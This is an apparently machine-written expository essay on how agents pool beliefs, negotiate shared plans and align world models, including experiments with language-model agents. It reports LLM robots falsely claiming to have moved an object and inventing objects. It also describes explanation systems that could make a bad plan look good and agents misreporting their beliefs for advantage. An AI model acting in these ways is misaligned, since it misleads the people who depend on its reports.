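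The 74% makes sense if exactly one of the two models is right and both were equally likely to be right at the start. Ana gave the storm four times the probability that Ben did, so its arrival is evidence for her model. Her weight should rise to 0.8 and his should fall to 0.2, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Averaging with equal weights after the storm ignores that Ben made the worse forecast. Agents who revise their weights this way get 74% whether they average before or after updating.

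Logarithmic pooling with fixed weights gives the same answer whether the agents pool before or after updating on the same evidence. For each possibility, the agents multiply their probabilities and take the square root, then rescale the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, a storm with a flood gets √(0.72 × 0.02) = 0.12 and a storm without a flood gets √(0.08 × 0.18) = 0.12, so the chance of a flood in a storm is 50%. Pooling 90% and 10% after the storm arrives also gives 50%. The order makes no difference because updating multiplies both agents' probabilities for each possibility by the same factor, which multiplies the square root of their product by that factor too.

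But the result of logarithmic pooling depends on the ontology. Suppose Ana gives 40% to a river flood, 10% to a drain flood and 50% to no flood, while Ben gives 10%, 40% and 50%. Both give 50% to a flood of some kind. If they pool "flood" and "no flood", the chance of a flood stays at 50%. If they pool all three possibilities, the geometric means of their probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the chance of a flood falls to 0.4/0.9, or 44%. Splitting "flood" into two kinds changes a probability they agreed on. Logarithmic pooling also gives zero probability to anything that either agent considers impossible.

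Ana and Ben can choose a fixed-weight rule that is unaffected by how they divide up events or one that is unaffected by when they pool, but a fixed-weight rule has both properties only if it copies one of them. Kevin McConway showed in *Marginalization and Linear Opinion Pools* (1981) that a rule must be a weighted average if there are at least three possibilities and the pooled probability of each event depends only on the agents' probabilities for that event, in the same way for every event. Unless one agent has all the weight, a weighted average with fixed weights gives different answers depending on whether the agents pool before or after updating on evidence. Christian Genest proved a general form of this conflict in 1984.

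### What pooling does to a network

A Bayesian network is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Even if Ana and Ben agree on the arrows, averaging their probabilities can change the arrows as well as the tables. Suppose both consider rain and a closed sluice gate independent, but Ana gives each a probability of 80% and Ben gives each 20%. The averaged model gives each 50%, and gives both together (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 34%. Independence would require 25%, so the averaged model contains a link between rain and the gate that neither agent believes in.

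Logarithmic pooling keeps rain and the gate independent in that case, but it can make them dependent when they have a common effect. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that rain and a closed gate are independent and that each has a probability of 50%. They also agree on the probability of a flood, except when it rains with the gate closed, where Ana says 90% and Ben says 10%. With equal weights, pooling takes the square root of the product of their probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The square roots add up to less where Ana and Ben disagree, so the pooled probability of rain with a closed gate falls from 25% to 17%. The probability of rain falls from 50% to 44%, although they never disagreed about rain.

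In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (1999), David Pennock and Michael Wellman proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, no pooling method can always preserve a network's structure, even when all the agents agree on it. But if the agents agree that two variables are independent given all the others, logarithmic pooling preserves that independence. For example, if rain affects closures only through floods in both agents' models, the same is true in the pooled model. When two variables have a common effect, the agents must add a link between them before pooling. The pooled network then has the same structure as the enlarged one, but the extra links can make its probability tables much bigger.

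Averaging the tables one by one is a shortcut that preserves the arrows, but the result depends on which way they point. In the storm example, suppose both agents give a flood a 10% chance if there is no storm. Averaging the tables then gives a 50% chance of a storm if the arrow runs from storm to flood, but 39% if it runs from flood to storm, even though the tables describe the same opinions in both cases. This matters less if the arrows represent causes, because the agents then have a reason to draw them in one direction.

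Ana and Ben can limit the damage by pooling only the probabilities they disagree about. If she gives a flood 33% and he gives it 50%, they can agree on a figure in between. She keeps her probabilities for rain given a flood or no flood, he keeps his for closures, and they combine these with the agreed figure using the product rule. Her overall probability of rain will still change, because the agreed probability of a flood is higher than hers was.

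## How can agents agree on a plan while their models differ?

Pooling gives Ana and Ben one set of probabilities, but at least one of them must then act on numbers they don't believe. They could instead each keep their own model and agree only on what to do. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what form such a plan must take when two parties share a machine that acts for both.

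### Serving each party by its own beliefs

Suppose Ana and Ben share a repair crew. Ana wants it on the riverbank and Ben wants it on the bridge. Each morning a scheduling program checks whether it is raining and then sends the crew out. To either agent, a whole day of the crew's time is worth 30, half a day is worth 20, and no time is worth 0. Ana gives rain tomorrow a 90% chance and Ben gives it 10%. (The numbers come from Critch's example of a robot that divides a cake.)

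If the program splits the day, each agent gets 20. If it sends the crew to Ana when it rains and to Ben when it is dry, each agent expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan because Ana thinks rain is 90% likely and Ben thinks dry weather is 90% likely.

A policy is a rule for what the machine will do after anything it might observe. Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both parties, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

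1. The program can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected values it can achieve form a region without dents. Every point on the region's outer edge then maximises some weighted sum of the two values. A policy is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises

   w_Ana × E_Ana[U_Ana] + w_Ben × E_Ben[U_Ben]

   for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Here E_Ana[U_Ana] is the value Ana expects by her own beliefs.
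2. Ana's expected value is a sum over everything the program might observe. Each observation *o* contributes P_Ana(*o*) × E_Ana[U_Ana | *o*], and the same goes for Ben.
3. The program can decide separately what to do after each observation. After seeing *o*, it must therefore maximise

   w_Ana × P_Ana(*o*) × E_Ana[U_Ana | *o*] + w_Ben × P_Ben(*o*) × E_Ben[U_Ben | *o*].

The program multiplies each party's weight by the probability the party gave to what happened. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and it rains. Ana's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1 so that they sum to 1. Giving Ana the whole day now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20, so she gets the crew for the whole day. If it is dry, the weights reverse and Ben gets the crew instead.

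A program with fixed weights can't follow this plan. With equal weights it splits every day, whatever the weather, and Critch shows that any other fixed weights also leave at least one agent worse off than the plan does. Fixed weights are enough only if the agents have the same beliefs, because both weights then change by the same factor. Critch's rule then reduces to Harsanyi's earlier one, which is to maximise a fixed weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

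The parties don't need a joint model for this. Critch lets each party's model have its own set of possible states, so Ana's can contain soil moisture and Ben's can contain traffic. The parties only have to agree on what the program can observe and do. The program must still be able to run both models, and the parties must know each other's beliefs.

The weights change as they did in opinion pooling when the storm arrived, but here they also determine how much each agent's wishes count. The program behaves as if a hidden coin toss at the start had decided both whose model is true and whose goals are right, and it were working out the result. Critch calls the coin a fiction. Ana gets more influence because both agents preferred a plan that gave it to her if it rained, not because her good forecast makes the riverbank matter more than the bridge.

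Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule with a program that moves around a simulated frozen lake. Two parties wanted the program to reach different goals. The first believed that every move succeeds, and the second believed that a fifth of moves slip. When no moves slipped, the program first headed for the second party's goal, but turned towards the first party's after eight successful moves. Each success multiplied the odds in the first party's favour by 1/0.8, so eight multiplied them by about six.

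On a slippery lake, the first move slipped. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. Similarly, if Ana's model gives zero probability to floods from blocked drains, she would lose all her influence over the program the first time it observed one. Before agreeing to such a plan, she should make sure her model gives some probability to everything the program might observe.

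The losing party may also want to leave. Desai and colleagues estimated what the second party would expect to gain at each point of the run without slips. This expected gain stayed high until the program turned away from that party's goal, then fell sharply. A plan like this therefore needs a commitment that the loser can't easily break.

A Pareto optimal plan can also be unfair. If Ana's starting weight is 0.96, she still has 73% of the weight after a dry morning, so she gets the crew every day. That policy is Pareto optimal, but Ben would do better hiring his own crew. Critch leaves open how the parties should choose the starting weights, and notes that each will compare the plan with what it could get without an agreement.

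### Agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs

The agents accept the crew plan only because they disagree about rain, so the plan is partly a bet on the weather. Whether or not it rains, one agent gets 30 and the other gets nothing, when both could have had 20.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, argues that this kind of agreement, which he calls spurious unanimity, should carry no weight with a policymaker. Under the Pareto principle, society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. Mongin replies that a policymaker needs a reason to rank one option above the other, and that this reason has to come from people's reasons for their preferences, not from the preferences alone. If the town council had to approve the crew plan, it would find that Ana supports it because she thinks rain is likely and Ben supports it because he thinks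 rain is unlikely. The council can't accept both reasons.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of an amendment that some voters want to pass and others want to reject. Each side believes that more than two-thirds of all voters agree with it, so everyone supports deciding by a two-thirds rule, but at least one side is wrong about the outcome.

*No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) offers one way to detect such cases. It requires that everyone prefer the plan and that there be some shared belief under which everyone would still prefer it. The crew plan fails the second requirement because no single chance of rain makes both Ana and Ben better off. If *p* is the chance of rain, Ana gains from the plan only if 30*p* > 20, so *p* must be above 2/3. Ben gains only if 30(1 − *p*) > 20, so *p* must be below 1/3.

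Ana and Ben's agreement to close the bridge tonight passes the test, because Ben's reason, the deck repairs, holds whatever the river does. If both believed Ana's forecast of a peak, both would still want the closure. Mongin's definition covers any agreement between people with different reasons, so it would count this one as spurious too. The definition seems too strict, because the council can accept both reasons at once. In the agreements between judges that Sunstein describes, the reasons are also often different but compatible.

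*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) points out that even agents with the same beliefs can agree for contradictory reasons if those beliefs are vague. Suppose Ana and Ben both think only that the chance of rain is somewhere between 10% and 90%, and each judges a plan by its worst case. Someone offers to replace the crew plan with one worth 10 to each of them. Both accept, because the crew plan would be worth only 3 to Ana if the chance of rain were 10%, and only 3 to Ben if it were 90%. Ana is thus guarding against dry weather and Ben against rain, yet at a 50% chance of rain the crew plan would be worth 15 to each. The paper proposes restricting the Pareto principle to people with the same tastes.

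*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes results by Hylland and Zeckhauser and by Mongin, who showed that disagreement about probabilities leads to dictatorship if a group must follow every unanimous preference and choose as one rational agent would, with a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. The paper finds that the problem remains for some more flexible kinds of group preference. Critch's machine avoids dictatorship by tying its goals to its beliefs. In effect, it treats "Ana's model is right" and "Ana's goals count" as a single hypothesis, while an ordinary rational agent would keep them separate.

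How much these objections matter depends on who bears the risk. Ana and Ben can reasonably bet the crew's time if the crew is theirs. But if losing the bet would leave a bridge used by thousands of people unrepaired, the council shouldn't treat their agreement as evidence that the plan is good. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) describes a method that could help the council examine the reasons for the agreement. It puts two people's arguments into one graph, in which arguments of different strengths support or attack possible agreements. An agreement counts as common ground if the arguments for it are stronger than those against it. The graph also shows whose reasoning each argument comes from, so the council could check whether two supporting arguments contradict each other.

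Before they bet, Ana and Ben should also ask why they disagree so strongly. Critch assumes they have already taken each other's views into account and still disagree. If Ben has weather data that Ana hasn't seen, his willingness to bet should make her less sure of rain. Critch suggests she might offer him some of her weight in exchange for his data, but leaves the terms of the trade as an open problem.

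### Settling beliefs or planning around them

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes two separate research directions for AI systems that serve several people or institutions. The first is to help the parties resolve disagreements about facts. In an everyday example, a workshop organiser's guests wrongly think the venue is hard to reach, and the organiser can correct them by advertising that it is a 20-minute taxi ride from the airport. In a harder case, two AI developers each think their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. If a trusted third party could help them agree in advance on who would win a race, they might join forces instead of racing and give the likely winner slightly more influence.

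The second direction is to find plans that the parties can accept when discussion can't bring their beliefs or values any closer. Critch and Krueger compare the parties to company directors who disagree about priorities. A good chief executive may find a plan that partly meets every director's concerns, and standard bylaws settle in advance how a director can leave if the disagreement persists.

Both directions have side effects. A service that pushes people towards agreement without pushing them hard enough towards the truth could lead to groupthink. And if machines become good at finding plans everyone accepts, people will no longer have to settle their disagreements to get things done. Critch and Krueger warn that people's beliefs could then gradually become less accurate.

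Critch's shifting weights should reduce this second danger, since a party that predicts badly loses influence. But the weights change only in response to what the program observes. If Ana and Ben make the same predictions about the program's weather readings but disagree about whether last year's repairs weakened the riverbank, the weights will never change. The program will keep serving each of them according to their own view of the riverbank, and neither will have a reason to find out who is right.

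### Why an agent might misreport its model

The parties also have to tell the machine what they believe, and they may gain by lying. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Ben honestly reports a 10% chance of rain, but Ana reports 50% instead of her real 90%. If it rains, her weight rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and she still gets the whole day. If it is dry, her weight falls only to 0.5/1.4, or 36%, so the machine splits the day. By her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27. Ben expects only 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than the 20 he would get from always splitting the day.

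Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems. Critch and Krueger want a system in which nobody regrets sharing information, just as bidders in certain auctions never regret bidding honestly. They suggest letting each party confide in the AI system privately, so that the other parties can't exploit that party's confusions or punish it for its views. This protects honest people, but it wouldn't stop Ana from reporting 50%.

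*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) studies this problem for agents that bargain with each other directly. Its example is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. For the crew, this means Ana and Ben can each insist on going first or yield, and if both insist, they quarrel and the crew goes home.

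Two agents, Ana and Ben, each have a noisy estimate of what the outcomes are worth. By default, each agent works out who should go first to maximise the total value, then goes first or yields accordingly. Because of the noise, each agent favours Ana half the time and Ben half the time. In a quarter of games, both agents decide to go first and they clash. In another quarter, both yield. The agents have the same aim and follow the same rule, so these failures come entirely from the difference between their models.

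In collaborative game specification, the agents try to agree on a model before they act:

1. Each reports its estimate, which it may distort in its own favour.
2. If the two reports are close enough, the agents average them, and both follow the plan that is best in the averaged model.
3. If the reports are too far apart, the agents go back to their defaults.

Agents who accept each other's reports never clash, because they follow the same model. Clifton ran 1,000 simulated games in which the agents' designers chose how much each agent would distort its reports, from zero up to σ, which reflects the size of the noise. Exactly one pair of choices was an equilibrium, meaning neither designer could do better by changing only their own agent.

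The simulation is weak evidence that refusals keep agents honest, because the agents accepted any two reports that differed by less than 8σ. If σ is the standard deviation of normally distributed noise, even two agents that distorted their reports by the full σ in opposite directions would trigger a refusal only about once in 90,000 games. Their distortions would also cancel out in the average.

Still, Ben has good reason to refuse reports that are far from his own. If he accepted every report, Ana could exaggerate the value of her going first until the average always favoured her. If he refuses distant ones, exaggerating could send them both back to their defaults, which may clash. To deter her, he has to refuse some honest reports too, since he can't tell a lie from an honest estimate with a large error. With a cutoff of 2σ, two honest agents would reject each other's reports about 16%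 of the time. A looser cutoff would reject fewer honest reports but let Ana exaggerate more. The refusals also come when the agents' estimates are furthest apart, which is when their defaults are most likely to clash.

Ben wouldn't need to refuse as often if he could check Ana's report, for example by inspecting her repair records. Clifton notes that verifying reports would be better than relying on unsupported messages. He also warns that agreeing on a model can make things worse if the model is wrong. Two governments that both underestimate false alarms could agree on a model in which keeping nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch looks safe.

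The later paper *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) concerns agents that may fail to coordinate in games like Chicken. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the agents play that guarantees them a better result than their default play. For example, Ana and Ben could agree to toss a coin for the crew whenever both insist. This helps them both as long as they insist no more often than before, but they may be tempted to insist more often because doing so has become less risky.

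### Bargaining over what a word means

Averaging two reports works only if both describe the same quantity. Ana and Ben may first have to agree on what counts as a flood, and their interests may conflict over that definition too. If the town has a single flood siren, each will want it to follow their own definition.

*Bargaining over a common categorisation* (LiCalzi and Maagli, 2015) models such a negotiation as a game. All possible cases lie in a disc, which each agent divides into two categories with a straight line. Here each point is a kind of night, with "flood" on the left of the line and "no flood" on the right. The agents must settle on one common line. One agent chooses its top endpoint on the disc's edge, and the other chooses the bottom endpoint at the same time. Each agent wants the common labels to differ from its own on as few nights as possible.

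If the agents' original lines don't cross, they disagree about only one region, which one of them calls a flood and the other doesn't. Whatever one agent gains there, the other loses, so neither concedes anything at the end it controls.

Lines that cross fit Ana and Ben better, since only Ana counts wet meadows as floods and only Ben counts blocked underpasses. If an agent keeps its own end of the line close to its original position, it gains in one disputed region but risks losing more in the other. If the original lines cross at right angles at the centre of the disc, then in equilibrium each agent moves its end by 22.5 degrees, a quarter of the way towards the other agent's line.

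Both ends of the common line are then on the same side of the disc, so the line misses the centre. A small triangle between the line and the centre contains nights that both agents used to call floods and must now call "no flood". LiCalzi and Maagli call this a retraction of consensus. The triangle covers about 5% of the disc, and each agent changes its label on about 30% of the disc. If both had moved their ends halfway, by 45 degrees, the line would have passed through the centre. They would have kept all their shared labels, and each would have changed its label on only 25% of the disc.

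LiCalzi and Maagli don't claim that their model is general, and real negotiators rarely choose opposite ends of a line without talking. But Ana and Ben could easily make the same mistake if Ana wrote the rule for the river and Ben wrote the rule for the roads. They should check the combined definition against nights that both already call floods. They can also avoid bargaining over the word "flood" by keeping two terms, "river flood" and "road flood", and negotiating only which should set off the siren.

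## How well do people and AI systems align their models when they plan together?

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on their definitions and both want to keep people safe on a flood night. Ana controls the sluice gate, Ben controls the roadblocks, and each sees things the other doesn't. Complexity theory shows how much easier their planning would be if they saw the same things, and experiments with people and language models show how close a pair can get to a shared view by talking.

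### What a shared view is worth in theory

Ana and Ben each need a rule for what to do after anything they might have seen. The planning problem is whether some pair of rules earns at least a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013, first released in 2000) proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in exponential time.

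Planning is PSPACE-complete for a single agent that sees only part of the situation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Exact methods for one agent take exponential time in the worst case, while any method for two agents will probably take doubly exponential time.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. For example, a floor might be a million tiles wide and a million long, with rules about which kinds of tile can lie next to each other. Ana and Ben each see one randomly chosen position, without knowing the other's, and name a kind of tile for it. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, or tiles that can't touch for neighbouring positions. To be sure of never losing a point, they must agree in advance on a layout for all trillion positions, which may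 be extremely hard to find. If they could tell each other their positions, they would only need to agree on tiles for those two.

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that if messages are free and can contain everything an agent observes, the agents can't do better than to share it all. Their problem is then PSPACE-complete, like a single planner's, or solvable in polynomial time if their combined observations reveal the whole situation. If messages can have a cost, the problem is NEXP-complete, as it is without communication, because a high enough cost effectively rules out sending messages. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, likewise found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they studied.

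*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the gap between PSPACE and NEXP to the lack of a common belief state, meaning one set of probabilities for the current situation, based on everything the agents have seen. A task in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) shows how such a state can help. Two language models each get a map of the same maze with some squares hidden, and they must agree on every move. The two maps together contain enough information to solve the maze, so a pair that pooled them would not need to explore.

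These theorems assume that a single planner designs both agents' rules from one correct model, so they measure the value of sharing observations between agents who already have a common world model. If Ben streamed his camera data to Ana and she couldn't interpret it, she would gain very little.

### Explaining a plan by changing the person's model

Ben may know something that makes his plan better than the one Ana expects. Critch's policies would serve Ana and Ben each according to their own beliefs, but Ben could instead try to change Ana's beliefs. In model reconciliation, an AI system looks for the smallest change to a person's model that makes the system's plan look optimal to them.

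*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a robot called Fetch that has to move a block. Fetch must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple. Tucking the arm makes it crouch automatically. The person knows none of this, so when Fetch plans to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down, the tuck looks to them like a wasted step.

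The two models differ in three facts. The search starts from the person's model and adds one fact at a time:

| Fact added to the person's model | Best plan in the changed model | Does Fetch's plan look optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving requires a tucked arm | pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
| Moving requires a crouch | pick up, crouch, move, put down | No, because it seems to leave out the crouch |
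| Tucking produces a crouch | pick up, move, put down | No, because the tuck still seems unnecessary |

The first fact is enough, so the search stops there. If no single fact had worked, it would have tried pairs, then sets of three. With ten differences there are 1,024 possible sets, and the program has to find the best plan again to test each one. On block-stacking problems, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. The explanations can be much shorter than the full list of differences. In four rover problems with ten differences each, one or two facts were always enough.

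The person now accepts the plan but still doesn't know that tucking produces a crouch. If she later learns that moving requires a crouch, the plan will look wrong again, because she will think Fetch has to crouch separately. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also search for the smallest explanation that no later correction can undo. For Fetch this takes two facts, for example that moving requires a crouch and that tucking produces one. Even then, the aim is only to agree on one plan, so the two models can still differ about everything else.

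The search only moves the person's model towards the robot's. If Ben's records are wrong, it will find the shortest way to make his bad plan look good to Ana. Chakraborti and colleagues note that she could ask the system to correct its own model, but their method doesn't look for such corrections. They also warn that a planner allowed to make other changes could persuade people with claims that its own model contradicts. Ana should check every proposed change, as she could check Ben's claim about summer floods before they join their theories.

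The method also assumes that the system knows the person's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that assist people, because the user would have to describe their whole mental model. It instead uses a language model to predict, from the user's question, how the user's model differs from the robot's. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations that work for each of several models the person might have. *CogInstrument* (2026), which was tried with 12 people, displays the user's causal reasoning as a map they can edit.

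A system could also ask the other party what it knows and wants. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), people and language models tried to persuade someone to choose a particular proposal. OpenAI's o1-preview did better than people when it was told what the other party knew and wanted. People did better when the persuader had to find this out. They asked about everything relevant roughly 40% of the time, while the models did so at most 23% of the time.

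Finally, the method assumes that people can recognise an optimal plan and care whether a plan is optimal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions whether explanations need optimal plans. For systems that combine continuous quantities, such as water levels, with discrete actions, no program can always find the best plan. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that several explanations can tie for smallest, and that users value some of them more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

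### Do people accept such explanations?

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with a simulated rescue. A robot inside a damaged building knows which paths rubble has blocked and which have opened, while its human commander has an old map.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. The 12 participants who could mark as much as they liked mostly gave every difference. The 10 who had to keep their explanations short mostly gave the smallest set of differences that showed the plan was optimal, which is what the algorithm searches for.

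In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable. They won 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged correctly, including on maps where the explanation showed only that the plan would work. But the study had no comparison group without explanations. And because all the robot's plans worked, it couldn't show whether people would notice if the robot's map was wrong.

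The robot can avoid explaining by following the plan the person expects, but that plan can have a higher cost. The robot's own best plans had a cost of 5.5 on average and took 2.5 map changes to explain. Plans that were optimal on the person's map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one change. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their own map, perhaps because people find it hard to work out the best route.

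### Two robots that talk

Language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences, which might let agents align their world models without a special algorithm. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tested this in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) with two simulated robots that tidy a house. A separate copy of a language model controls each robot. The robots start in different rooms, and only one can clean, fill or switch on objects. Each has a private world graph, a tree of the rooms, furniture and objects it has seen.

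In the silent version, the robots can't communicate. In another, they can send messages, but each message takes up a turn. In a third, they can attach messages to their actions without using an extra turn. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measured conflict as how often the two robots chose the same action on the same object when choosing at the same time.

Alignment was measured by dividing the number of things both robots had seen by the number at least one had seen. The calculation was then repeated after adding to each robot's list the things its partner had mentioned. Suppose one robot has seen a lamp, a book and a table, and the other has seen the table, a kettle and a cup. Their overlap is 1/5. If the first robot mentions the lamp, the overlap rises to 2/5. If it instead mentions a vase that neither has seen, the overlap falls to 1/6, because only the listener's list gains a vase.

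They ran 100 tasks and compared the versions on the 80 that finished in all of them. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Messages | Tasks completed | Conflict | Messages per task | Overlap in things seen | Overlap in things seen or heard of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 94% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cost a turn | 53% | 1.5% | 3.8 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Cost a turn, encouraged | 47% | 0% | 4.2 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
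| Free | 41% | 22% | 13.4 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Free, encouraged | 39% | 1.4% | 19.2 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Talking almost eliminated conflict for Sonnet but lowered its success. Conflict and success also fell for the other two models when sending a message used up a turn. Conflict fell by 93 percentage points for Sonnet, 60 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41 for Mistral Large. Success fell by 37 points for Haiku and 5 for Mistral. The sample may have been smaller than 80 tasks, because Sonnet's five unrounded success rates all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 51, but not to whole numbers out of 80.

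Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame the content of the messages. Between 60% and 69% of the objects the robots mentioned were ones neither had seen. The robots invented some of these objects and took others from the instructions, expecting to find them. When sending a message used up a turn, only 12% of mentions told the partner about something the speaker had seen and the partner hadn't. The share was even lower when messages didn't use up a turn, because the robots kept repeating nearly identical status reports.

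In one task, the robots had to gather a kettle, a lamp and a backpack. One robot began by saying it had moved the kettle, although it hadn't. The other replied that it couldn't find the kettle, then confirmed that the move was complete. After failing to find the lamp and the backpack, they agreed to skip them. They completed none of the task, while the silent pair had completed 83% of it. Talking sometimes helped. In a task with a toy pineapple and some toy food, it raised the share completed from a third to 100%, because one robot told the other exactly where it had put the pineapple.

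Invented objects are probably only part of the explanation. Free messages reduced the overlap less than costly ones did, yet the robots completed fewer tasks with free messages. If we ignore mentions of unseen objects, robots that sent costly messages reached an overlap of about 0.86, but silent robots reached 0.92 just by exploring the same house. The measure also counts an invented object as a disagreement even when both robots believe in it, whereas the problem with the kettle was that they agreed on something false. Nobody has tested whether filtering out invented references would restore success.

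All three language models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. However, *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) tested agents that had to make joint decisions from partial information and concluded that they were still not reliable. The agents exchanged too little information, combined it badly and made mistakes in reasoning and mathematics, but discussion also gave them chances to notice and correct errors.

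### People with AI partners

Researchers who study teams call the overlap between members' models a shared mental model. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) divides it into knowledge of the task, the equipment, members' skills and who does what. The review also reports that decades of research on human teams link better shared models to better performance.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and GPT-5.2 could develop shared names for things. A director described 12 pictures of similar baskets in order, and a matcher had to pick them out from 16. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets. The experiment involved 103 people in 89 pairs, and GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off.

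| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | rose from 80% to over 90% |
| AI | AI | 18 | fell from 92% to 77% |
| AI | Person | 17 | started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round |
| Person | AI | 22 | lowest in the first round, and didn't improve |

Human pairs also needed fewer words with each round, because they settled on short names such as "scary rodent". The AI director sometimes described baskets in the wrong order or added new details to a description that had already worked. Some human matchers asked it questions at first and then gave up.

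Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no hint of an ability to build common ground, meaning knowledge that both partners know they share. This seems too strong, because when they switched on its reasoning in a few games between two AI players, accuracy stayed between 83% and 100% and was at least 92% in the last round. The players didn't improve steadily, but they had little room to, since each basket counts for 8 percentage points. The researchers didn't test the reasoning versions with human partners, which is the case that matters for Ana.

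In a 2026 experiment by Jones and colleagues, pairs named abstract shapes over 50 rounds. Pairs of people and pairs of AI systems both improved, but mixed pairs of a person and an AI system did poorly, even when the researchers told the model to write more like a person. The AI pairs' success suggests that mixed pairs may do poorly partly because people and models develop shared names in different ways.

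A shared view can help people and AI systems work together when conversation alone doesn't. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1. A helper who could see the target pattern told a worker which four of 24 pieces to place, and people played either role. In half the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress, and those pairs solved significantly more puzzles. Neither group improved significantly over four puzzles, although with 20 people per group the study could have missed a modest improvement.

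Human pairs in earlier studies talked more when they couldn't see each other's work, but the human-AI pairs didn't. People working with an AI helper often replied only "done" or "ok", even when the helper couldn't see what they had done. Ana and Ben might therefore gain more from a live map they can both see than from longer messages, provided they read the map the same way.

None of these experiments shows a human–AI pair beating its better member, because the tasks need two players. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI systems together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially at making decisions. Some individual pairs may still have beaten both members. In the basket game, human–AI pairs never beat the better of the all-human and all-AI pairs. The all-AI pairs led in the first round and the all-human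 pairs in the last. Human–AI pairs might do better with the calibrated conversations that let two forecasters improve on each other, but these experiments didn't use them.

### Proposals for a shared formal model

Designers could give agents one explicit model to share, rather than relying on them to align their private models by talking. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) proposes a network of statements such as "this person is a courier", each with a probability and a record of where it came from. An ontology would keep the probabilities consistent. For example, if a camera system put the probability that an object is a cup at 90% but the probability that it is a container at only 60%, software would adjust the numbers, because every cup is a container.

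Soru's main example is a security camera that sees someone with a box at the gate at 10 p.m. To decide whether to raise the alarm, the camera would combine burglary rates from the police, usual delivery hours from the carrier and the household's own orders. If the household cancelled an order, only the probability for that order would need changing by hand, and the others would update automatically. This would appeal to Ana and Ben because each could publish probabilities without handing over a whole model.

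Soru presents this as a vision, without an experiment. The proposal also has problems that Ana and Ben already face. Soru lists the amount of computation required, the unreliability of probabilities from language models, and uncertainty about whether two identifiers refer to the same thing, which is the problem of finding correspondences. As with the sluice keepers, probabilities from different publishers may also be impossible to combine, even if every pair of publishers agrees on what they share.

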